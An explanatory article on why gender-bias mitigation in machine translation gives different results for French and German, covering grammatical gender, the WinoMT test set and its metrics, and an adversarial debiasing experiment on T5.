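# Why gender debiasing of machine translation gives different results in French and German

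## How English, French and German mark a person's gender

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Gender bias in machine translation is a skew in how these systems write about people. For example, a system may translate a female mechanic as a man because of her job, or make almost everyone a man when the source text doesn't specify gender. Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, drew attention to the problem in 2014, and the language-processing experts she raised it with thought they could fix it. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on the subject and found many proposed remedies, but none that was clearly best. English into German is the most studied case (58 papers), followed by English into French (47) and Spanish (46).

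English marks a person's gender mainly in a few pronouns. French and German mark it in many more words, so a translator often has to specify a gender that the English sentence does not.

### Grammatical gender, referential gender and agreement

Grammatical gender is the class a noun belongs to. French has two classes, masculine and feminine, and German adds a third, neuter. The gender of nouns for things is mostly arbitrary. The word for "moon", for example, is feminine in French (la lune) and masculine in German (der Mond). Articles, adjectives, participles and pronouns change to match the gender of their noun, which linguists call agreement.

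*A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition with one more condition. A language has grammatical gender if all its nouns fall into classes, if dependent words agree with the noun, and if the classes correlate considerably with sex. French and German meet all three conditions, but English does not sort its nouns into such classes.

Referential gender is the gender of the person a word refers to, as the text presents that person. In "My neighbour lost her keys", the pronoun "her" presents the neighbour as a woman, though the noun "neighbour" can refer to anyone. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* explains that English typically combines a neutral noun with a gendered pronoun in this way, while in German and French the noun itself tends to express the person's gender. A noun's grammatical gender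 does not always match the person's gender, however. French "la personne" is feminine even when the person is a man, and German "das Mädchen" ("the girl") is neuter.

| | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun classes | none | masculine, feminine | masculine, feminine, neuter |
| Articles ("the", singular) | the | le (m.), la (f.), l' before a vowel | der (m.), die (f.), das (n.) |
| Occupation nouns | mostly one form: developer | often two: développeur, développeuse | mostly two: Entwickler, Entwicklerin |
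| Third-person pronouns (singular) | he, she, they, it | il, elle | er, sie, es |

These are the forms for the subject of a sentence. German articles and pronouns also change with case, the noun's role in the sentence, so "der" also appears before feminine nouns, as in "mit der Designerin" ("with the female designer"). In the plural, French "les" is used for both genders, while German "die" is identical to the feminine singular. *Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* uses this contrast to compare how French and German readers picture people. Some French occupation nouns, such as "journaliste", have a single form for everyone, and German "sie" can mean "she" or "they".

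In English, "the vet" can refer to anyone. German has "der Tierarzt", which goes with "er", and "die Tierärztin", which goes with "sie", and the article, noun and pronoun must all match (example from Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026, *GRUFF*).

In French and German, the masculine can refer specifically to men or serve as a generic form for a mixed group or for someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. French "musiciens" can mean a group of male musicians or a mixed group. Readers accept the generic meaning less easily than grammar books suggest. Gygax and colleagues describe experiments in which French speakers had trouble accepting that a person introduced as a sister belonged to a group of "musiciens". But the convention is old and common, and it adds a great many masculine forms to ordinary text.

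### One sentence in three languages

In the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", only the word "she" shows gender. Grammatically, "she" could refer to either person. It more likely refers to the developer, since people less often object to their own designs, and on that reading the developer is a woman.

A French translation is "La développeuse s'est disputée avec le concepteur parce qu'elle n'aimait pas le design". Four words mark the developer as female: the article "la", the noun "développeuse", the participle "disputée" with its extra -e, and the pronoun "elle". In German the sentence could be "Die Entwicklerin stritt sich mit dem Designer, weil sie das Design nicht mochte", where three words mark her gender, "die", "Entwicklerin" and "sie". The verb "stritt" is the same for a man or a woman, and so is the participle in the alternative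 "hat sich gestritten".

The English doesn't specify the designer's gender. Both translations above make the designer a man ("le concepteur", "dem Designer"), but a woman ("la conceptrice", "der Designerin") would be equally correct. A careful human translator might rephrase to avoid the choice, or use a newer inclusive form, such as a German noun with an asterisk ("Designer\*in"). Machine translation systems seldom do either. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) tested translation systems on English texts that left a worker's gender open. On average, the French and Greek output kept it open in fewer than 15% of cases.

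The gender chosen for the designer also affects whether the pronoun clearly refers to the developer. If the designer is male, "elle" and "sie" can only refer to the developer, so the translation is clearer than the original. If the designer is female, the pronoun is as ambiguous as it was in English.

Choosing the wrong gender for the developer does more damage. If both people come out masculine, the feminine pronoun has nobody to refer to. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) records Google Translate making this error in Spanish, with a masculine baker ("el panadero") and then "ella" ("she") for the same person. If the developer comes out masculine and the designer feminine, the sentence reads naturally but now means that the designer disliked the design, and a reader who has only the French or the German cannot tell that it is wrong.

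### How a translation model arrives at a form

A translation model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text. It writes the translation from left to right in small pieces, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, given the English sentence and the pieces it has already written. For an English sentence x and a translation made of pieces y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

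P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probabilities come from training, and nobody writes rules of French or German grammar into this procedure. The program usually outputs the most likely continuation or one that is nearly as likely.

Suppose that for the developer sentence a model gives "Le" a probability of 0.7 and "La" a probability of 0.3 (the figures are invented). A program that always picks the most likely piece will write "Le" every time, rather than 70% of the time. A moderate imbalance in the training text can therefore become a consistent one in the output. After "Le", the noun "développeur" is far more likely than "développeuse", and the participle then has no feminine -e.

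The second part, keeping the words consistent, seems to be the easier one. Mewes and colleagues gave seven language models German sentences with a gap in place of a pronoun and compared the probabilities the models assigned to four candidates. After a masculine or feminine noun, the matching pronoun was almost always the most probable, even with no other sentence for context. Performance dropped sharply only when the text mentioned another person with a different pronoun. The experiment did not involve translation, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the problem lies more in choosing a gender than in making the other words agree with it.

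The usual outcome of that choice is the masculine default, where a system translates people as masculine when their gender is unclear, or even when the context indicates otherwise. The obvious explanation is that masculine forms are more frequent in training data. Stanovsky and colleagues suggested that male roles are more common there, and the generic masculine puts masculine forms even into text about women. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues measured the default with 9,805 English texts covering 436 occupations. Their score compares the share of masculine forms p with an even split, as (p − 0.5) / 0.5, so that 0 means parity and 1 means masculine every time. Google Translate scored 0.92 for French, which means 96% of the forms were masculine. The lowest-scoring of the six systems, a version of Meta's translation model NLLB, produced 83% masculine forms.

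Most of those systems date from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern has lasted. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has almost no gender marking, into languages such as Spanish and French. Every system tested showed a systematic preference for masculine occupation forms.

Translation systems learn stereotypes, like the default, from their training text. If that text has mostly female nurses and male mechanics, they will probably write "infirmière" and "mécanicien" whatever the sentence is about. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors were among the few occupations translated mainly as feminine. For jobs that people rate as typically female, Google Translate's French was about 55% masculine overall, but the systems usually gave each occupation the same gender from text to text. On average,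 they gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80% of the texts, and 293 of them in every text.

The two tendencies can also conflict. Most systems used masculine forms for specialised secretaries in French more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of the people in that occupation in France are women. So I would not assume that the output reflects the labour market, or even common prejudice.

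The developer sentence does contain a cue, the word "she", but translation systems often fail to use such cues. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct if the Italian occupation noun changed accordingly. TowerInstruct, a 2024 language model specially trained for translation, got 36.7% of the pairs right. Llama 2, the 2023 model it derives from, got 13.1%. An earlier paper from the same group, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), found that translations often lack the feminine form despite "she" when the job is stereotypically male, as "developer" is.

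### Debiasing

Debiasing is any change to data, training or output that aims to reduce gender bias in translations. A debiased system may still have some bias, which is why Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) prefer the term "bias mitigation" in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*.

Some researchers change the training data by adding sentences that contradict gender stereotypes or by tagging sentences with the speaker's gender. Fleisig and Fellbaum argue that such changes may leave part of the problem in place, because training can amplify a bias beyond what the data contain. They instead change the training process. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict gender from the translation model's internal representation of a sentence, and they train the translation model to make that prediction fail.

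Other methods change the output without changing the model. A rewriting program can turn a masculine translation into a feminine or neutral one, and Google Translate and DeepL offer both masculine and feminine versions of some simple sentences. A user can also prompt a large language model for a particular form. The amount of rewriting depends on the language. To make the developer a woman, a program has to change the article, the noun and the participle in French, but only the article and the noun in German, if the pronoun is already right.

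Using fewer masculine forms does not necessarily make translations better. Manna and colleagues found that accuracy for women was 23.3% with Llama 2 and 52.0% with TowerInstruct, while accuracy for men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. A good method translates "the developer" with the form that matches the pronoun, feminine with "she" and masculine with "he". Either form is acceptable for "the designer", so bias shows only in the pattern over many sentences.

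Fleisig and Fellbaum tested two variants of their debiasing method on T5, a Google language model from 2020, and got different results in French and German. In French, one variant was best on all three of their measures of gender bias. In German, that variant was best on one measure and the other variant was best on two. The English test sentences and the starting model were the same for both languages. Bias is similar across languages, which gives some reason to expect a method to work about equally well in each. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared each system's choices for the same occupations in French and in Greek and found an average correlation of 0.757.

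## How the gender accuracy of a translation is scored

Fleisig and Fellbaum took their three measures of gender bias from WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences with a program that scores translations of them. Stanovsky and colleagues released it in 2019. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) wrote that they knew of no other significant test set that allowed comparisons across several languages. The program needs no human translation to compare against, because it checks only whether one particular person in each sentence has the same gender in the translation as in the English.

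### The test sentences

WinoMT combines two test sets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias. Both were made for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of test sentences covering 60 occupations. Each sentence mentions a person by occupation and another participant, and a pronoun refers to one of them. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. In the paired sentence, the pronoun refers to someone who was already dead, so it must be the passenger. Each sentence has versions with "she", "he" and "they", which gives 720 sentences. Ten crowdworkers judged each one, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended reading.

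Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias from 40 occupations. Here, both people in each sentence have an occupation. The stereotypes are based on US labour statistics. If most people in an occupation are women, "she" is pro-stereotypical and "he" is anti-stereotypical, and the reverse holds for occupations with a male majority. About 20% of developers in these statistics are women, so "she" is anti-stereotypical for a developer. The 50% cut-off is crude, because editors (52% women) count as stereotypically female in the same way as secretaries (95%).

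*Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the resulting split: 1,584 pro-stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones and 720 others. By gender, WinoMT has 1,826 male, 1,822 female and 240 neutral items. (The columns in the original paper actually add up to 1,822 male and 1,826 female, but the difference is too small to matter.)

The neutral items are the Winogender sentences with "they", and it is unclear how they should be translated into French or German. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) argues that accuracy on ambiguous sentences has no meaningful interpretation, because a single correct label cannot capture what a system should do. The neutral items still count toward the total, so a system that gets every male and female item right and every neutral item wrong has an accuracy of 93.8%.

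### From a translation to a verdict

The scoring has four steps. The example here is a German translation that Saunders and Byrne's own system produced from the English sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty".

1. The system under test translates the sentence. Saunders and Byrne's system wrote "Der Reiniger haßt den Entwickler, weil er den Raum immer schmutzig lässt".
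2. A word-alignment program, fast_align, matches English words to German ones. It learns the matches from the test sentences and their translations. Here it should link "developer" to "Entwickler".
3. A morphological analyser, a program that reads grammatical features from a word's form, finds the gender of the aligned noun. "Entwickler" is masculine.
4. The scorer compares this with the label of the English sentence. The pronoun is "she", so the label is female and the translation counts as wrong.

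The third step needs a different tool for each language. Stanovsky and colleagues used spaCy for French and DEMorphy for German, so a difference between French and German scores may partly come from the tools. The German analyser can also return neuter, which French grammar doesn't have.

In this example the pronoun is wrong too ("er" instead of "sie"), but the scorer doesn't check it. The scorer also ignores adjectives, participles and the gender of the cleaner, which the English leaves open. A translation with "die Entwicklerin" followed by "er" would therefore count as correct, although a German reader would find the mismatch jarring.

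Sometimes the program finds no gender because the translation leaves the person out, the alignment fails or the analyser cannot read the word. These cases count as errors. In *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020) applied WinoMT to systems from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. They considered excluding the cases where no gender was found, but each system would then have had a different test set. About 1.5% of the German cases were unreadable, compared with about 13% of the Russian ones.

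Counting unreadable cases as errors can lower a system's score by about nine percentage points. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) first translated 288 WinoMT sentences into German, then tested how well commercial systems carried the gender over into other languages. In French, DeepL scored 83.3% with unreadable cases counted as errors and 92.5% without them, while Google Translate scored 64.2% and 73.0%. Manna and colleagues found that 9% to 13% of their Italian translations were unreadable, and they note that papers rarely report this share.

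### The formulas

Gender accuracy is the simplest of the scores:

accuracy = 100 × (people translated with the right gender) / (all people tested)

The next score uses F1, which combines two quantities. For masculine forms they are:

precision = (men translated as masculine) / (everyone translated as masculine)

recall = (men translated as masculine) / (all men in the test)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

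The feminine F1 works the same way. F1 is useful because a system can raise its recall for one gender by overusing that gender. A system that translates everyone as masculine has a masculine recall of 100%, but half of its masculine forms are wrong, so its masculine F1 is only 67%.

Three further scores describe the bias:

ΔG = masculine F1 − feminine F1

ΔS = score on pro-stereotypical sentences − score on anti-stereotypical sentences

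M:F = (people translated as masculine) / (people translated as feminine)

ΔG and ΔS are in percentage points and should be close to 0. A positive ΔG means that the system does better with men, and a positive ΔS means that it does better when the person fits the stereotype. Saunders and Byrne added the masculine-to-feminine ratio, M:F, which should be close to 1. They found that it rises and falls with ΔG but is easier to interpret.

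Papers define ΔS using different scores. Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as a difference in F1, and *Dual Debiasing* (2025) still does. Saunders and Byrne define it as a difference in accuracy, as do Fleisig and Fellbaum. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2020) also defines it that way. Kocmi and colleagues give one definition in their text and the other above their results.

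I think the disagreement over whether ΔS uses accuracy or F1 is mostly a problem of wording. The code of Stanovsky and colleagues scores the full, pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets in separate runs, and Kappl found that the published calculation of ΔS uses accuracy. Papers that ran this code should therefore have comparable values, even if they describe the metric differently. Using F1 would also require deciding how to handle the separate F1 scores for each gender, which the 2019 paper doesn't mention.

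### Why a low ΔS can hide a strong bias

Suppose a system uses masculine forms for 75% of people whatever the context, and the test has 100 men and 100 women. The system gets 75 men and 25 women right, so its accuracy is 50%. Of its 150 masculine forms, 75 are right, which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 60%. Of its 50 feminine forms, 25 are right, which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 33.3%. ΔG is the masculine F1 minus the feminine F1, or 26.7 points.

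The system ignores occupations, so it gets half of the pro-stereotypical sentences and half of the anti-stereotypical ones right, and ΔS is 0. The table compares it with three other invented systems (without neutral items).

| Invented system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | M:F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% masculine, whatever the context | 50 | 26.7 | 0 | 3 |
| 50% masculine, whatever the context | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
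| Always follows the stereotype | 50 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Always right | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four systems have a perfect ΔS, but two of those three ignore the pronoun. ΔG has a similar weakness, since it is also 0 for a system that guesses at random or always follows the stereotype. Both differences are therefore of little use unless accuracy is reported with them.

Saunders and Byrne warned that ΔS can get worse while the translations get better, after this happened with their English–Spanish system. Before any debiasing, the system had a ΔS of only 2.0, which would normally be an excellent result, but its accuracy was 49.6%, its ΔG was 36.7, and it produced 6.3 masculine forms for every feminine one. They then trained it a little further on the sentences in its original training data that contained gendered words. Accuracy rose to 53.0%, ΔG fell to 24.3 and the ratio fell to 4.0,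 but ΔS rose to 10.8. This can happen because a system has to produce some feminine forms before stereotypes can affect where it puts them.

Kocmi and colleagues scored 13 English–German systems in 2020, and the one with the lowest ΔS (5.9) also had the lowest accuracy (49.5%) and the highest ΔG (34.5). Across their four target languages, more accurate systems tended to have a higher ΔS, with a correlation of 0.58. They suggest that better systems may rely more on stereotypes, but part of the correlation could also come from weak systems that translate nearly everyone as masculine.

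The German system that Fleisig and Fellbaum started from fits the same pattern. Before debiasing, it had an accuracy of 53.7%, a ΔG of 27.5 and a ΔS of 1.5, close to the first invented system in the table. Their French system started with almost the same accuracy (53.5%) but a ΔS of 15.3. The German ΔS was already so low that it could get much worse but hardly improve.

The he/she pair test of Manna and colleagues detects this kind of system more directly. A system that ignores the pronoun gets one sentence of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50%, but it scores 0 on pairs. Llama 2, which did badly on the pairs, still had an accuracy of 48.9% on individual sentences. Manna and colleagues also replaced the pronouns with "they" to see what the models do without a gender cue. TowerInstruct, the best of the three models they tested, then used the masculine in 75.2% of the readable cases, so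 the share in the worked example is realistic.

Good scores on all of these measures would not show that a system is unbiased. Rudinger and colleagues say their sentences can demonstrate bias but cannot prove its absence, and Zhao and colleagues say the same of theirs. Both sets consist of artificial sentences about occupations.

### French and German scores in 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems in eight languages. The companies have since changed their systems, so the French and German results are out of date, but they show how the two languages compared before anyone tested a debiasing method on WinoMT.

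| System (2019) | French accuracy | French ΔG | French ΔS | German accuracy | German ΔG | German ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | 44.7 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate | 55.2 | 17.7 | 24.9 | 62.4 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| SYSTRAN | 45.0 | 44.0 | 9.4 | 48.6 | 34.5 | 10.3 |

Accuracy was higher in German than in French for three of the four systems, with an average of 61% against 52%. The exception was Google, which also had a better ΔG in French. Microsoft's ΔG was 36.4 in French and 0.0 in German. On ΔS, two systems did better in French and two in German.

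Microsoft's German result also shows that a system can have a good ΔG and a poor ΔS. It did equally well with men and women overall (ΔG), but it was 30 points better when their jobs were stereotypical for their gender (ΔS). SYSTRAN had the lowest ΔS in both languages, but its high ΔG and low accuracy suggest that this was because it translated most people as masculine.

Stanovsky and colleagues noticed that three of the four systems were more accurate in German than in any of the other seven languages. They suggested that German's similarity to English might explain this, but did not test the idea. It seems a plausible partial explanation, since connecting a pronoun with the right noun may be easier when the two languages have similar sentence structures. But it can't explain why Microsoft's accuracy was 29 points higher in German than in French while Google's was 4 points lower, because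 both systems were translating between the same languages. Differences in the companies' training data and models must also have mattered a great deal.

Later baselines are also inconclusive. Stafanovičs and colleagues trained their own systems in 2020 and, before debiasing, measured gender accuracy of 66.7% in German and 48.6% in French. The German system produced 2.6 masculine forms for each feminine one, and the French system produced 5.5. The German system was clearly more accurate, but it also had more training data, with 64 million sentence pairs to the French system's 39 million. The systems that Fleisig and Fellbaum started from were equally accurate in both languages, and French had the lower ΔG.

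Some systems still score low in more recent tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* reports French accuracies of 52.1% for OPUS-MT and 51.0% for M2M100, two openly available translation models. Kappl's sentences, which are translated from German into French, are easier because a German noun such as "Managerin" already shows that the person is a woman. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 89.4% of them right, but Google Translate got only 64.2%.

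### How accurate the scorer is

Stanovsky and colleagues compared the program's gender labels with human ones. For each system and language, two native speakers marked the gender of the person in 100 randomly chosen translations, which gave 9,600 annotations. The program's labels matched 87% of these on average, and more than 85% for every language and system. The annotators agreed with each other only 90% of the time, partly because some translations were incoherent, so 87% is close to the highest match that could be expected.

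Some of the errors came from the languages themselves. The French article "l'", for example, gives no clue to the noun's gender.

The effect of a 13% disagreement rate on a comparison depends on how the errors are distributed. If the scorer confused masculine and feminine at random in 13% of sentences, a perfect system would score 87%, and systems with true accuracies of 60% and 70% would score about 57% and 65%. Such random errors shrink the measured difference between two systems, so they can't explain a large gap.

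Systematic errors are more of a problem. If the scorer missed 10% of correct feminine forms in French but none in German, a French system that got every gender right would lose about 5 points of accuracy, and its ΔG would rise from 0 to about 5. Much of the error cancels out when two methods are compared in one language, because the same tool scores both outputs. It doesn't cancel out between French and German, or when one method produces more of the forms that the tool scores incorrectly.

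There is little published evidence on such errors in French or German. Stafanovičs and colleagues found no notable difference in how well three analysers recognised masculine and feminine forms, but they tested this in Latvian. The 13% is probably too high for German. Their German system scored 89.0% when it was given the correct gender of each person, which would hardly be possible if the scorer got one sentence in eight wrong. The French system scored 81.5% under the same conditions, but the figures don't show whether the translations or the scorer caused the difference.

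Kocmi and colleagues improved the scoring by listing the common Czech and Polish translations of every occupation, with their genders, and using the analyser only when a word was ambiguous or not on the list. Their programs agreed with human judgments in 96.3% of Czech cases and 98.8% of Polish ones.

Even with a perfect scorer, chance would affect the results. If the 3,888 sentences were independent of each other, the accuracies of two systems would have to differ by about 2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. ΔS compares two sets of 1,584 sentences, so its margin is about 3.5 points. The real margins are probably wider, since the sentences reuse the same few dozen occupations. The ΔS of 1.5 for Fleisig and Fellbaum's German starting point therefore can't be distinguished from 0. Among the 2019 results, Microsoft's 29-point lead in German is far too large to come from chance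 or scoring errors, but Google's 4-point lead in French could come from the way the two tools read the nouns.

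## The experiment that found different results in French and German

In 2022, Fleisig and Fellbaum applied the same two debiasing variants to a French and a German translation system that started out about equally accurate on WinoMT. Both variants helped both systems get more people's gender right, but one worked better for French and the other for German.

Fleisig and Fellbaum used adversarial debiasing, in which a second network, the adversary, learns to guess gender from the translation model's output, and the translation model learns to make those guesses fail. Their method has two variants, which differ in how they define the protected variable, the quantity the adversary tries to guess.

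### How the adversary changes training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell developed this form of the method in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) and tried it on simpler tasks. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected variable. Without debiasing, the model wrongly predicted a high income for 9.2% of lower-earning men and 2.5% of lower-earning women. With debiasing, the rates were 7.0% and 6.5%, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

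A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and training tries to lower it. The gradient of the loss, written ∇, is the direction in which a change to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training therefore takes a small step in the opposite direction. If L_P is the translation loss and L_A is the adversary's loss, adversarial debiasing replaces the usual gradient ∇L_P with this expression:

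∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Both gradients concern the translation model's weights. The adversary has its own weights, which ordinary training adjusts to lower L_A.

- ∇L_P improves the translation, as in ordinary training.
- The projection, proj, is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting it stops the model from improving its translations in ways that also help the adversary.
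- α∇L_A makes the adversary's guesses worse. The number α sets how strongly it does so.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (2, 0) and α = 0.5. Ordinary training would lower both weights, and lowering the first would help the adversary. The projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A is (3, 0), so the expression is (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, raising the first a little and lowering the second. This still improves the translation, and it makes the adversary do worse.

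Without the projection, the expression would be (2, 4), and the step would still help the adversary. Without the α term, it would be (0, 4), and the step would neither help nor hurt the adversary. Zhang and colleagues expected that a model trained without the α term would still end up helping the adversary, because individual training steps are noisy.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the method achieves its fairness goal under certain conditions, but acknowledged that neural networks rarely meet those conditions. They also called the training "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings can quickly make it fail. In the income task, they had to increase α during training. Fleisig and Fellbaum don't report their α. Their two protected variables are on different scales, so the same α could have a stronger effect in one variant than in the other.

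The fairness goal in the translation experiment is demographic parity, which means that the output is statistically independent of the protected variable:

P(ŷ) = P(ŷ | z)

Here ŷ is the model's output and z is a value of the protected variable. Taken literally, parity is the wrong goal for translation, because the correct French or German word for "developer" depends on whether the English pronoun is "she" or "he". A model with complete parity would ignore the pronoun and translate about half of the people with the wrong gender.

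Fleisig and Fellbaum describe their aim less strictly, as removing gender information beyond what a correct translation needs. Another fairness goal, equality of odds, fits that aim better because the adversary also sees the correct translation, so the model is not penalized for including the gender information it contains. They note that their method would need few changes to use equality of odds, but they report results only for demographic parity.

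### The two protected variables

The first variant uses a gender direction, the line in the model's vector space along which words such as "he" and "she" differ most. Fleisig and Fellbaum calculated it in four steps:

1. They took ten pairs of male and female words, such as "he" and "she" or "him" and "her".
2. They ran the words through T5 before fine-tuning and recorded the vector that the model produced for each.
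3. They calculated the difference between the two vectors in each pair.
4. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main direction of those differences.

The protected variable for a sentence is the projection of its vector onto this line, a single number that measures how far the sentence lies towards the "she" end or the "he" end. The method masks the pronouns in the model's translation before the adversary predicts this number, so the adversary has to use other traces of gender.

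Zhang and colleagues had used a gender direction for word analogies. For the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to …", their original model ranked "nurse" first, followed by "nanny". After debiasing, "nurse" was still first, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" came next.

The second variant sets the protected variable to 1 if a sentence has a feminine pronoun, −1 if it has a masculine one and 0 if it has both. This takes less computation because it requires no vectors.

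The two variables can have different values for the same sentence. For "The nurse said that he was tired", the pronoun rule gives −1, but the gender direction could give a value on the feminine side if the model strongly associates nurses with women. An adversary that predicts the gender direction's value targets the model's stereotypes about occupations more directly, so the gender direction should in theory reduce ΔS more than the pronoun rule does.

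Fleisig and Fellbaum don't specify whether the pronoun rule counts pronouns in the English sentence or in the translation. If it counts English pronouns, the labels mean the same thing in both experiments. If it counts French or German pronouns, the labels contain different errors in each experiment, since "elle" can refer to a table and "sie" can mean "they".

It is also unclear what the adversary takes as input. Fleisig and Fellbaum describe it as the output of T5's "second encoder", but T5 has one encoder, which processes the English sentence, and one decoder, which produces the translation. If they mean part of the encoder, the adversary works on a representation of the English, which French or German grammar can affect only indirectly. The grammar of the target language affects the decoder directly, so any explanation based on German grammar is more plausible if they mean the decoder.

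### The model and its training data

The experiment used T5-base, a version of T5 with about 220 million parameters. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5. The unlabelled text in T5's pre-training was all English, but the pre-training also included translation from English into French and German. T5 could therefore already translate into both languages before Fleisig and Fellbaum trained it further. They added the adversary only during this further training, called fine-tuning.

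T5-base is small by current standards. The language models that Manna and colleagues tested in 2026 have about 7 billion parameters each, but they did not generally translate gender more accurately than older encoder-decoder systems. T5's age alone is therefore no reason to dismiss the result.

For each language, Fleisig and Fellbaum fine-tuned the model on 100,000 sentence pairs from the WMT 2014 translation corpus. They chose pairs with at least one gendered pronoun, because most sentences in the corpus don't mention anyone whose gender is marked. They then masked the gendered pronouns in the English sentences, probably to make the adversary use less obvious signs of gender, such as occupations.

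Masking also means that the fine-tuning data never paired "she" with "elle" or "sie", so the model's ability to use the pronouns in WinoMT must have come from its earlier training. Fleisig and Fellbaum don't mention whether they also masked the pronouns for the baselines, the systems without debiasing. If they did, masking may have trained the baselines to ignore pronouns, and part of the later improvement could come from undoing that. If they didn't, the debiased systems differ from the baselines in both the masking and the adversary, and the adversary may not be responsible for the whole change.

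### The results

The table shows the main test results. BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by counting the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. The other three scores come from WinoMT.

| Language and system | BLEU | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, baseline | 30.7 | 53.5 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| French, gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
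| French, pronoun rule | 33.0 | 62.9 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| German, baseline | 28.4 | 53.7 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| German, gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| German, pronoun rule | 29.9 | 78.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

In French, the gender direction gave the best results on all three measures of gender bias. In German, it was best only on ΔG, which fell from 27.5 to 2.4, while ΔS rose from 1.5 to 7.3. The pronoun rule gave the best German accuracy (78.9%) and the lowest German ΔS (0.8). Fleisig and Fellbaum report that both variants raised accuracy on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so the higher German ΔS means that accuracy rose more on the pro-stereotypical ones.

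The methods also ranked differently on translation quality, with the pronoun rule getting the highest BLEU score in French and the gender direction the highest in German. Only the French gender-direction system scored below its baseline. Fleisig and Fellbaum suggest that the adversary may have improved quality by preventing overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new text.

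They also give two sample translations into French. One is of the sentence about the developer who did not like the design. The baseline made the developer a man ("le promoteur", which usually means a property developer). The gender-direction system wrote "La développeure a contesté la conception parce qu'elle n'aimait pas le design". The developer is now a woman and the pronoun matches, but the translation leaves out the designer and has the developer challenging the design. WinoMT would still count this translation as correct, since it checks only the developer's gender.

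In the other sample, "The physician hired the secretary because he was highly recommended", the baseline translated "the secretary" as a woman. The system with the pronoun rule wrote "Le médecin a embauché le secrétaire parce qu'il était hautement recommandé", which is correct throughout.

### How the starting points affect the comparison

The French and German results look more alike in their final scores than in their changes from the baseline. With the gender direction, the French system ended with a ΔG of 2.7 and a ΔS of 9.0, and the German system with 2.4 and 7.3. The gender direction seems to worsen stereotyping in German and reduce it in French mainly because the baselines had very different ΔS values.

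With the pronoun rule, ΔS fell by only 0.4 points in French and 0.7 in German, and both changes are far too small to distinguish from chance. The German system with the pronoun rule has a very low ΔS because the German baseline's ΔS was already very low. If the German baseline had started at 15, as the French one did, the gender direction might well have been best on ΔS in both languages.

Much therefore depends on whether the German baseline's ΔS of 1.5 means that it relied little on stereotypes. The score is weak evidence of that, because a masculine default can hide stereotypes, and the baseline's accuracy and ΔG suggest that it translated most people as masculine. If the scorer classified nearly every noun as masculine or feminine, those two figures fit a system that gets close to 90% of the men right and fewer than 30% of the women. The same calculation for the French baseline gives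 about 80% and 35%, although nouns the scorer couldn't classify make that estimate less reliable.

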